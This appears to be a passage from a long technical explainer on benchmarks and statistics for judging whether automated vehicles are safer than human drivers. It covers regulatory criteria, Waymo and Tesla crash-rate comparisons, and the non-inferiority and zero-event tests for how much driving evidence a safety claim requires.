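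A system can pass a risk balance test and fail a driver model test, or the reverse. A system with a positive risk balance may crash where an attentive person would not, as long as it prevents enough crashes elsewhere. Regulation 157 does not allow this for preventable collisions. A system could also pass every simulated cut-in and still be worse than human drivers overall, for example if it brakes without reason and cars behind run into it. Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit in their own proposal, since rules like RSS cannot show whether automated vehicles will be statistically better than people.

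### The legal tests compared

| Rule | Reference | Required result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ordinance | Vehicles driven by people | Higher safety | In force since 2022 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Competent and careful driver | No higher risk | In force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Accident data, competent and careful driving, and the state of the art | Manufacturer's own criterion, which authorities assess | In force, amended in March 2026 |
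| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent drivers, and road safety without automated vehicles | Equal or higher safety than the drivers, and better road safety overall | Passed, with the full system planned for 2027 |
| UN global rules, 2020 draft | Human driver | Equal or safer performance | Wording not agreed in the draft |

The EU regulation for fully automated vehicles gives manufacturers the most discretion, because they define their own acceptance criteria. They must take into account any available information on accidents, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art, but these can support different criteria. For example, a manufacturer that relies on the regulation's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour has in effect chosen a benchmark close to the average driver.

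The latest amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), does not change that choice. It adds technical requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at very low speed, but leaves the general requirements in Annex II unchanged. It also prepares for cars with this function to be sold in unlimited numbers. Since 2022, the EU's small-series scheme has limited each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations per year. The Commission is lifting this limit for valet parking first, so it still applies to robotaxis.

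The British Act combines two comparisons. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety in Great Britain will be better than it would be without those vehicles. A vehicle can meet one aim and not the other. If robotaxis drive as safely as a careful and competent person but are so cheap that thousands of commuters stop taking the train, road traffic and road deaths could rise even though the robotaxis meet the first aim. A robotaxi that falls short of the first aim might still improve road safety if its passengers would otherwise have driven home drunk.

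Parliament passed the Act in May 2024. The government asked for evidence on the safety principles in 2025 and planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. The UN's work on global rules has also taken years. In March 2026 the European Commission still described the UN framework as evolving, and gave alignment with it as a reason for changing several EU definitions.

### Turning the balance into a procedure

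Engineers have tried to make positive risk balance a goal that carmakers can work towards from the first design onwards. In 2022 they adapted PrOACT-URL, a framework from European drug regulation, and by 2023 BMW had a procedure based on it. They had also looked at rail and aviation, but drug companies' situation is closer to that of carmakers. Drug companies also have to show from limited data before launch that a product does more good than harm, and then watch for rare side effects. The engineers ruled out frameworks that put a price on accidents.

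PrOACT-URL has eight steps. The manufacturer carries out the first six:

1. Problem: describe the new system and where it will drive.
2. Objectives: decide how safe it has to be.
3. Alternatives: describe traffic without the system.
4. Consequences: estimate how the system changes the number and severity of crashes.
5. Trade-offs: weigh the favourable effects against the unfavourable ones.
6. Uncertainty: report how reliable the data and models are.

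The authorities then decide how much risk to tolerate and check whether their decision is consistent with earlier ones or would set a precedent.

To find out how safe human drivers are, the engineers divide the distance that cars travel by the number of collisions, which gives the average distance between collisions. On German motorways, this distance ranged from 591 to 782 million km for fatal collisions, depending on the year. Two companies that started from different years would therefore have very different targets for the same system. The engineers recommend averaging five years and adding a margin:

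target distance = average distance + 2 × standard deviation

With yearly values spread over that range, the margin adds roughly 20–30% to the average distance, which requires about a fifth fewer fatal collisions per kilometre. The French factor requires 80% fewer. The engineers also want a second safety factor for uncertainties in the design, and mention that drug regulators use a factor of 10 for some doses. A factor that large would require over 90% fewer. The size of the margin can therefore matter more than the choice between an average and a careful driver, and the second factor is largely a matter of judgement.

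The choice of collisions also affects the baseline. Suppose an automated system drives only on motorways and never above 130 km/h. The engineers still include a human driver's crash at 180 km/h, because the system would have prevented it by keeping to its own speed limit. This makes sense for predicting how many crashes the system will prevent, but it also puts speeding drivers into the baseline and makes the target easier to meet. Leaving those crashes out would give a stricter and more relevant comparison for a motorist who never drives faster than 130 km/h.

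Even the statistics for the average driver reflect the safety features of cars and roads as well as human skill. Many cars already brake automatically in an emergency, and guardrails stop some mistakes from becoming fatal. The engineers acknowledge that their figures describe the safety of today's traffic more than the skill of its drivers.

The new system has no crash records before launch and accumulates them slowly afterwards. In one of the engineers' examples, a carmaker sells 5,000 automated cars a year, and each drives 5,000 km a year on motorways in automated mode. After five years the fleet has driven about 310 million km, roughly half the distance human drivers cover between fatal collisions. The engineers therefore rely on simulation before launch, comparing the system with a model of a human driver in many versions of the same situation.

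In a demonstration, BMW's engineers found that a hypothetical motorway system had 57.3% fewer crashes than the modelled driver when another car cut in, and 11.5% fewer when passing a motorway entrance. It did no better, or slightly worse, when approaching the end of a traffic jam or when a pedestrian crossed the motorway, though the crashes with pedestrians were less severe. Crashes also became more frequent when the system stopped the car in its lane because the driver had failed to take over.

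A risk balance must also account for how often each situation arises, because a system changes that too. For example, a cautious car leaves long gaps that other drivers may use to cut in. With 57.3% fewer crashes per cut-in, cut-ins would have to become 2.3 times as frequent to cancel out the benefit. At motorway entrances, an increase of only 13% in conflicts would cancel it out. The engineers also simulate these frequencies and combine them with the crash risk in each situation.

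The result depends on the modelled human as much as on the automated system. If the model crashes too often, almost any system will look good. Ciuffo and colleagues examined an industry proposal that adjusted a driver model until its simulated crash rate was close to the real one on German motorways. They objected that the proposal lacked transparency and did not prove that the model or the scenario selection was representative. Matching the overall rate is a weak check, since a model could crash too often in cut-ins and too rarely in traffic jams and still have the right total. They considered risk balance a proper method for assessing automated vehicles once real crash data exist.

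### How much better is enough?

Kalra and Groves made the best-known argument for a modest requirement in *The Enemy of Good*, published by the American research organisation RAND in 2017. They compared allowing automated cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all the futures they modelled, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of American lives over several decades. Even cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent some deaths during the years spent waiting for better ones.

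As a simplified example of the argument, suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year and automated cars do half the driving as soon as they are allowed. Cars that are 10% safer save 50 lives a year. If cars that are 75% safer arrive after ten years whether or not the earlier cars are allowed, the early start has saved 500 lives by then. If developers learn faster from cars on real roads, the better cars arrive sooner and the gain is larger.

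But the better cars would save 375 lives a year. If crashes during the first ten years turned the public against automated driving, and the government banned it just as the better cars became available, a 16-month ban would wipe out the gain from starting early. Starting early would also save fewer lives, or none, if mainly careful drivers switched to the first cars. The argument for starting early is therefore strongest where regulators can keep the public's trust and automated cars replace a fair share of the most dangerous driving.

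In 2020, an expert group advised the European Commission to establish an objective baseline for comparing automated vehicles with others. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an independent organisation in Brussels, welcomed the group's work in *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020) but criticised the group for not taking a stronger position on what the baseline should be. ETSC wants automated vehicles to be "at least as good as most safe drivers on today's roads". This could mean the safest drivers or a majority of the safe ones, and the first reading is much stricter. A car that was only 10% better than the average would probably fail under both.

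Surveys suggest that the public also wants more than 10%. In a Chinese survey that Liu, Yang and Xu published in 2019, respondents wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan found similarly high demands in 2021, in three studies with 4,566 participants. They attributed these demands partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's tendency to think they drive better than average.

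That tendency is not always a mistake. A few dangerous drivers can raise the average crash rate so much that most people are safer than average. In the earlier example, careful drivers had 1 crash per million km and the average was 2, so a careful driver would need a car twice as safe as the average just to be no worse off. Demanding cars four or five times as safe goes well beyond that, but a buyer who rejects a 10% improvement on the average may be comparing the car with their own driving.

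## Comparing the crash rates of automated fleets and human drivers

After launch, researchers can count an automated fleet's crashes instead of simulating them. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. American operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, under its Standing General Order. Researchers compare the crashes in those reports with a human crash rate, which mostly comes from police records that leave out many crashes.

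### Building a fair comparison

The RAVE checklist has fifteen recommendations for such studies, five each on the quality of the analysis, its transparency and its interpretation. The first is to make crash and mileage data compatible between the automated fleet and human drivers. If a bias remains, Scanlon and colleagues advise researchers to test how much it affects the results or to err on the side of underestimating the automated system's safety. According to Waymo, whose employees helped write the checklist, work is under way to turn it into an international standard.

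Human crash rates vary widely by location. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore uses police records and traffic volumes from the counties where it operates, following *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. It includes only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and weights each part of a city by its own mileage there. If robotaxis drive mostly in busy districts, where people crash more often, an unweighted city average would make them look worse than they are.

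Waymo can't adjust the human benchmark for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than private cars do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

The next step is to count the same kinds of crash for automated fleets and human drivers. Operators report contact so gentle that few people would call the police about it. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Researchers can count only crashes with a clear-cut outcome, such as an airbag deployment, for both groups, or they can judge from each crash description whether an ordinary driver would have reported it.

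Towing is a poor measure of crash severity for robotaxis because operators recover any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which a tow truck removed only the automated vehicle, and 159 in which one removed the other party's. The federal files also contain duplicates and updated versions of the same report. Jang reduced 3,773 filings to 2,668 distinct incidents on public roads before making further exclusions.

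Researchers must then allow for crashes that human drivers don't report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported, so Waymo raises its human injury benchmark by about 47% (1 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.47). The unreported share may differ from city to city. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

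Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. This is the more cautious choice, because excluding crashes caused by others from Waymo's count but not from the human drivers' count would skew the comparison in Waymo's favor. The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, since police data also omit vehicles that weren't touched. If a cyclist swerves around a stopped robotaxi and falls, for example, the comparison excludes the injury.

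Empty trips are harder to account for because an empty robotaxi has no occupants to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among crashes serious enough for the comparison, someone was injured in 14% of those involving an empty automated car, 44% of those involving an automated car with passengers, and 66% of those involving human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in how often automated and human-driven vehicles' crashes caused injury. Restricting the analysis to occupied cars introduces a different bias, since trips with passengers may follow different routes and occur at different times than empty trips.

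Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the question. A city that wants to know how many people get hurt per mile of robotaxi traffic should include them, because the absence of a driver does prevent injuries, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi should exclude them.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's data hub covers Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human benchmark as exact.

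| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% | −85% to −99% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the first two results. They also support each other, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The third result is based on only three crashes, so the fall is clearly large but the 95% figure is very imprecise.

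Fatal crashes are too rare to compare separately. At the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have only about three deaths over this distance. Waymo includes deaths in the other categories and says it doesn't yet have enough mileage to report them separately. It also cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are predictions about reconstructed crashes, so they can't replace a count of the fleet's actual fatal crashes.

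The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. It had 88 of these, compared with 169 expected. It had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 13 expected, a difference that could easily be chance.

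In most of the rear-end crashes, another vehicle probably hit the robotaxi. Jang found that automated vehicles struck another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often. This comparison could overstate the difference if automated vehicles cause some of these crashes by braking abruptly, although Jang found no sign of that in how often the automated vehicles were stationary at impact.

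Jang had good reason to rely on the recorded points of contact rather than the companies' descriptions. In 26 crashes, the contact points indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other one. A language model's analysis of the companies' accounts gave the same result in only 7 of those crashes.

The peer-reviewed study behind the hub (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the study's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. The hub's later figures are similar and cover almost five times as many miles.

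Most of that work comes from Waymo's own researchers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, separately analyzed crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read 736 crash reports from several companies and judged that only 22% described something a person would normally report to the police (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same cities. The uncertainty interval for that reduction, accounting only for chance, is roughly 59% to 75%.

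The researchers' judgement adds further uncertainty. Jang had a language model read a similar set of reports against a written standard, and classed 27% as reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, the reduction would be about 60% instead of 68%.

IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the 82% that Waymo reports. Their San Francisco figures differ more, with IIHS finding only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reporting 90% fewer injury crashes. Both can be right, because they cover different crashes and periods, and Waymo weights its benchmark by neighbourhood. The IIHS figure is more useful to a resident who cares about damage to cars as well as injuries.

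IIHS's independent analysis relies partly on data from Waymo, which voluntarily supplied its mileage and wrote the descriptions of its own crashes. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other operators because they don't publish their driverless mileage. Jang instead compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and turns across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers'. But this comparison can't show whether an operator crashes too often, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

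### The same fleet against other benchmarks

Waymo's San Francisco fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. This is 90% below the human benchmark for San Francisco but only 66% below the one for Phoenix. The Phoenix benchmark is a poor match for San Francisco. A national average can be a poor match too, and Waymo advises against using one.

The benchmark for a single city can also change over time. In Waymo's figures to March 2026, the San Francisco benchmark was 7.25 injury crashes per million miles. Three months later it was 6.71. The benchmark is weighted by where Waymo drives, so it probably fell because Waymo had started to drive more in safer parts of the area. Waymo's crash rate stayed about 90% below the benchmark, but comparing its new rate with the old benchmark would have overstated the reduction.

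Insurance claims provide a different kind of benchmark. A claim against Waymo requires someone to hold the company responsible, so claims leave out many crashes that other drivers caused. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles with two groups of human-driven vehicles. The second group contained only recent models, which have better safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results:

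| Waymo's claims compared with | Property damage | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven vehicles | −88% | −92% |
| Recent models only | −86% | −90% |

The percentages barely change because Waymo has so few claims compared with either benchmark. But they imply that recent models had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average vehicle. A system only 10% better than the average vehicle would therefore be worse than a typical recent model.

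We can test Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes in the same way, by changing the benchmark or the count in a less favourable direction:

| Change | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Compare with recent models, assuming 20% fewer injury crashes | 78% |
| Remove the correction for unreported human crashes | 74% |
| Assume that every Waymo car carries passengers, using Jang's injury shares | 72% |
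| Make all three changes | 49% |

These calculations are rough because they apply ratios from one set of crashes to another. Removing the correction for unreported crashes is also harsher on Waymo than the evidence justifies. But Waymo's cars still do much better than human drivers, so the claim that they have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same streets is robust.

A comparison with careful drivers is less certain, because their mileage is unknown. Waymo's injury crash rate is 18% of the average, so careful drivers would need an injury crash rate 82% below the average driver's to match it. Waymo's rate would just meet the French target of 20% of the average, although its interval of 15% to 21% includes rates above the target.

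Waymo says no public data cover the crashes and mileage of taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. But Chen and Shladover compared the crash rates of Uber drivers with those of Waymo, Cruise and supervised automated cars in San Francisco in 2024, so a narrower comparison is possible where a company's data are available.

Robotaxis can have a lower crash rate per mile and still increase the number of crashes if they add traffic. Whether they do depends on how many of their miles replace human driving. At 18% of the human crash rate, 100 robotaxi miles cause as many injury crashes as 18 human-driven miles on the same streets. Injury crashes therefore fall if those 100 miles replace 50 human-driven miles, but rise if they replace only 10 because most passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home. Waymo replies that total mileage would have to grow by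 more than 80% before crashes increased, but this is the wrong calculation, because in the second case injury crashes rise however little total traffic grows.

### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer, brake and change lanes, but a human driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla has much more mileage than Waymo. But in its best-known comparison, the FSD data differ from the human benchmark in the crashes, vehicles and roads they cover, and in who is responsible for driving.

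In July 2025, Tesla's chief financial officer said that a car using FSD was ten times safer. According to Reuters (2026), Tesla had counted crashes in which its own cars' airbags deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many cars are towed after impacts too weak to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, repeated the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both Tesla and the national figures. He found that Teslas using driver assistance went about three times as far between crashes as vehicles nationally.

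Tesla says it chose the database of towed vehicles because the alternatives mostly cover either minor crashes or deaths. That is a reasonable argument for using the database, but not for using all of it. It also recorded airbag deployments, which Benedetti used.

The threefold difference also does not mean that FSD is three times as safe, because it partly reflects years of progress in automatic braking and other features. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8 years old. Koopman told Reuters, "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car."

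The type of road also affects the comparison. The early figures combined FSD with Autopilot, a simpler system for highways, where there are far fewer crashes per mile than in cities. In November 2025, Tesla removed Autopilot from the comparison and began to report highways and other roads separately. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) gives the new figures as 715 major collisions in over 3.6 billion miles, or one every 5.1 million miles. Tesla estimated the US average at one every 0.7 million miles, so it now claimed seven times fewer major collisions. If Benedetti's correction applied equally to the new figures, the factor of seven would shrink to a little over two.

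Tesla's new highway benchmark for US drivers is an estimate, because federal data have no breakdown that matches the company's. Tesla split the national crash rate between highways and city streets in the same proportions as the rates for manually driven Teslas. This assumes that the ratio of highway risk to city risk is the same for a twelve-year-old pickup as for a new Tesla. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman judges the company's report to be marketing rather than a serious safety analysis.

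Tesla considers the comparison with manually driven Teslas the most direct one, and it does solve some of these problems. The cars come from the same manufacturer and record crashes in the same way. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of tables supporting an application for European approval, gives collisions and mileage in North America for January to October 2025. From these, and from Tesla's estimate of the US average in November 2025, we get:

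| Benchmark | Major collisions per million miles | FSD's rate of 0.20, compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 1.43 | −86% |
| Teslas without active safety features, driven manually | 1.18 | −83% |
| Teslas with active safety features, driven manually | 0.51 | −61% |
| The same, adjusted to FSD's mix of roads | 0.39 | −49% |

The last row is the fairest comparison of the four. Highways accounted for 63% of FSD's miles but only 46% of the miles driven manually in Teslas with active safety features. To adjust for this, we multiply the manual collision rate on each type of road by FSD's mileage on it. This gives 753 expected collisions, compared with 382 actual ones. FSD looks about twice as safe as human driving against this adjusted benchmark of 0.39, but seven times as safe against a benchmark of 1.43.

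The difference holds across road types. Tesla reports 45% fewer major collisions on highways (95% interval 34% to 54%) and 40% fewer on local access roads (95% interval 21% to 55%). With so much mileage, chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Drivers decide when to switch FSD on, which may skew Tesla's comparison with manual driving. According to Reuters, research shows that people often avoid using driver assistance in complicated traffic. Tesla acknowledges that its figures don't control for congestion, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvres. The FSD group also contains only cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group probably includes older cars, because it covers 25 billion miles in ten months, about what Tesla's whole American fleet would drive.

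The road categories don't adjust for driver age either. If FSD users would have had 20% fewer collisions than other Tesla owners even without FSD, because of their age or habits, the 49% reduction would shrink to 36%. Comparing the same drivers on the same roads, with FSD randomly assigned to some trips, would remove much of this uncertainty.

Any remaining difference in crash rates reflects the human and the software driving together, so it can't show how safely the software would drive alone. Drivers may prevent some crashes the software would have had and cause others by taking over badly.

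Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The shorter window could miss a crash in which the driver took over from FSD in a dangerous situation more than five seconds before impact but could not avoid the collision. Senator Markey's office (2026) also pointed out in a letter to NHTSA that a crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. It asked the agency to require every company to report mileage, road types and the methods behind its public safety claims.

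Tesla's benchmark and road mix have kept changing. *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (Drive Tesla Canada, 2026) gives the US average as one major collision per 660,000 miles, compared with about 699,000 in the November report. That change alone makes FSD look 6% better relative to the average driver. By autumn 2026, Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions, according to the critical newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026).

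The newsletter also reports that the share of FSD's miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. At the 2025 rates, that shift would raise FSD's overall collision rate by about 7% even if its safety on each type of road stayed the same. The newsletter treats the growing number of crashes as a sign that FSD is getting worse, but critics, too, have to account for the mix of roads before drawing that conclusion.

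News reports about Tesla's robotaxis in Austin show how mismatched crash definitions can make a company look worse. Fortune (2026) compared the robotaxis' 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000, with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for a typical driver. This makes the robotaxis look four times as dangerous. But Tesla counts a minor collision only if the vehicle's speed changes by at least 8 km/h, while federal reports can include much gentler contact. The robotaxi crash rate may still be bad, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

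### From past miles to the next version and the next city

Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven with many software versions, which the company combines because smaller samples give less certain results. If the latest version had doubled the injury crash rate over the last 20 million miles, the total would have risen from 183 crashes to about 196, and the published reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

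Subtracting Waymo's March 2026 totals from its June totals gives a more recent crash rate. Over those 50.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 27 injury crashes, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 up to March. The drop could be due to chance, but the recent rate makes a large recent deterioration unlikely. The total since launch is much weaker evidence against one.

Waymo uses tests and a safety case, not the crash record, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It uses the crash record to check whether that process works, which is sensible. If the process has approved many versions and the fleet has kept crashing less than human drivers, that supports the next approval, though less strongly if the new version has different sensors or drives on a new kind of road. Unlike a bad habit in a human driver, a software fault can also affect every car in the fleet on the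 same day.

New cities raise a similar problem. In June 2026, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quoted Waymo as saying that its cars had had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same clean record. Waymo's cars have also had no such crashes in Los Angeles, but about 10 would be expected there, so that record is strong evidence that they are safer than human drivers. Waymo's hub lists a 100% reduction for both cities.

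Early results can also make a fleet look worse than it is. IIHS found that Waymo had 4% more police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Austin, where it had driven few miles by the end of 2024. With data to June 2026, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures count different kinds of crashes, but the first was based on too few miles to support a firm conclusion about Austin.

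EVWire reports collision data for Tesla's FSD from five European countries for April to July 2026. FSD had no collisions in 26.0 million highway miles, while manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 88 in 266.8 million. At the manual rate, FSD would have had between 8 and 9 collisions, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. However, drivers chose when to use FSD, and the data cover only spring and summer.

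Waymo's record also lacks winter conditions, because the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow. The comparison excludes freeways too, where Waymo had driven too little for a separate result. A good record on the streets of Phoenix and Los Angeles is a reason to let Waymo begin careful testing in a snowy city, but its 82% reduction in injury crashes does not predict how it would perform there in winter.

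## How much evidence a claim of "no worse" needs

Suppose a city's buses have 6 injury crashes per 10 million km, and a new driverless shuttle has 8 in its first 10 million km. The 95% confidence interval for the shuttle's rate runs from 3.5 to 15.8 per 10 million km. That range includes both 6 and 12, so the shuttle could be as safe as the buses or twice as dangerous. The operator can truthfully report no statistically significant difference, but this doesn't show that the shuttle is no worse. The less a shuttle drives, the larger the difference in risk that can go undetected.

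### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers handle this problem with a non-inferiority test. Before the trial, they decide how much worse the new treatment may be (the margin), and then they must show that the confidence interval excludes anything worse. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), guidance from the American drug regulator, FDA, covers this design for use when a superiority trial isn't possible, for example because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The European regulator, EMA, requires the whole two-sided 95% interval to lie on the acceptable side of the margin. A newer EMA draft also covers non-inferiority of risk profiles, so the test can apply to risks as well as benefits.

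With a margin of 20%, the shuttle may have at most 7.2 injury crashes per 10 million km. Here are three records it might have:

| Shuttle's record | Crashes per 10 million km, with 95% interval | Different from the buses' 6? | Non-inferior (below 7.2)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 crashes in 10 million km | 8.0 (3.5 to 15.8) | Not shown | Not shown |
| 50 crashes in 100 million km | 5.0 (3.7 to 6.6) | Not shown | Yes |
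| 660 crashes in 1 billion km | 6.6 (6.1 to 7.1) | Yes, worse | Yes |

In the last row, the shuttle is significantly worse than the buses but still passes the test. EFSPI, a federation of European drug-industry statisticians, raised this possibility in its comments on a draft of the FDA guidance. Both results can hold because the margin permits a small deterioration, and the shuttle's deterioration falls within it. An operator who reports only "non-inferior" omits the finding that the shuttle is significantly worse.

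The margin therefore matters as much as the data. EMA wants researchers to justify it on both clinical and statistical grounds, and says no rule covers every situation. For the shuttle, the clinical question becomes how many extra injuries the city would accept and what it would get in return. If the shuttles drive 50 million km a year, a 20% margin allows 6 extra injury crashes each year, and more if the city later uses the shuttle as the reference for its next system.

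The French requirement of "at least equivalent" doesn't include a margin. If we set the margin at zero, a shuttle exactly as safe as the buses has only a 2.5% chance of passing, however far it drives. The shuttle must be safer than the buses or be allowed a margin to have a good chance of passing.

### When nobody has died yet

Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet may have none. If they occur independently and at a steady rate of λ per km, the chance of driving n km without one is e^(−λn). To be confident at level C that the rate is below λ, the fleet must drive far enough that a clean record would have a probability of only 1 − C at that rate:

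e^(−λn) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the fleet has to drive three times the average distance between events at the limit.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the binomial version of this formula, which gives practically the same results. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so an automated fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support a claim of "no worse". A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes use for components, the distance falls to 64 million miles. The website Driverless Future argues that the calculation should use fatal crashes instead of deaths, which gives 291 million miles. Fatal crashes are the better unit because two deaths in the same crash aren't independent,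 but using them changes the result little.

Waymo's fleet had driven about 271 million miles by June 2026, though with many software versions and in only a few cities.

Many cars that are at least as safe as human drivers would fail this test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, one twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

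Showing that a car is better than human drivers usually takes much more driving. Kalra and Paddock use this formula:

n = λ_new × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λ_human − λ_new)]²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives a car whose true rate is λ_new an 80% chance of passing. A car with 20% fewer deaths would need 11 billion miles, and one with 5% fewer would need 215 billion. If developers accept a 50% chance that the car with 20% fewer deaths fails, 5 billion miles are enough.

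Kalra and Paddock mention that a non-inferiority test could reduce these distances. If we allow a death rate up to 10% above the human rate, the car with 20% fewer deaths needs 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would still need 57 billion.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this estimate and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection hardly affects the 11 billion miles, because the fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance. But for a car with 90% fewer deaths, the normal formula gives only 70 million miles, a quarter of what a fleet with no deaths needs, so the zero-event formula should be used there instead.

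The human death rate also changes, from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 and about 1.20 in 2024. Using the 2024 rate lowers the required distance from 275 million miles to 250 million, so the test gets easier when human driving gets more dangerous. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known exactly, and point out that allowing for its uncertainty would require more miles.

### Two years on one line

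We can apply the zero-event formula to the targets that STRMTG's crash rates and corrections produce for automated road transport in France:

| Target | Distance without a fatal crash | Distance without a non-fatal injury crash |
|---|---|---|
| Urban public transport | 530 million km | 26 million km |
| Other roads | 2.4 billion km | 41 million km |
| National roads | 1.9 billion km | 48 million km |
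| Motorways | 7.9 billion km | 133 million km |

Suppose a line has five shuttles that each drive 50,000 km a year. After two years, they have driven 500,000 km without an injury crash. At this pace, the line would need about 2,100 years without a fatal crash to support the public transport target, and about 9,500 years to support the target for other roads.

Two years without an injury crash are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the line has fewer than 6 such crashes per million km. That limit is about ten times the recorded rate for French urban public transport. But as with GAME's two-year rule for reference systems, a clean record hardly separates a good line from an average one. A line with the recorded French rate has a 74% chance of no injury crashes in two years, and a line that just meets the targets has a 94% chance.

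The same two years are better evidence about the risks of more frequent events, such as boarding. If passengers boarded a million times and the doors injured nobody, then with the same confidence the injury rate is below 3 per million boardings.

Pooling data from several lines also helps. A hundred such lines would cover 50 million km in two years, enough to support either of the non-fatal targets for public transport and other roads if nobody was hurt. This assumes the lines are similar enough to count as one system, but STRMTG treats every route as unique. Data from a hundred easy routes would also be weak evidence of how safe a difficult one is.

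### Starting with a belief in the new system

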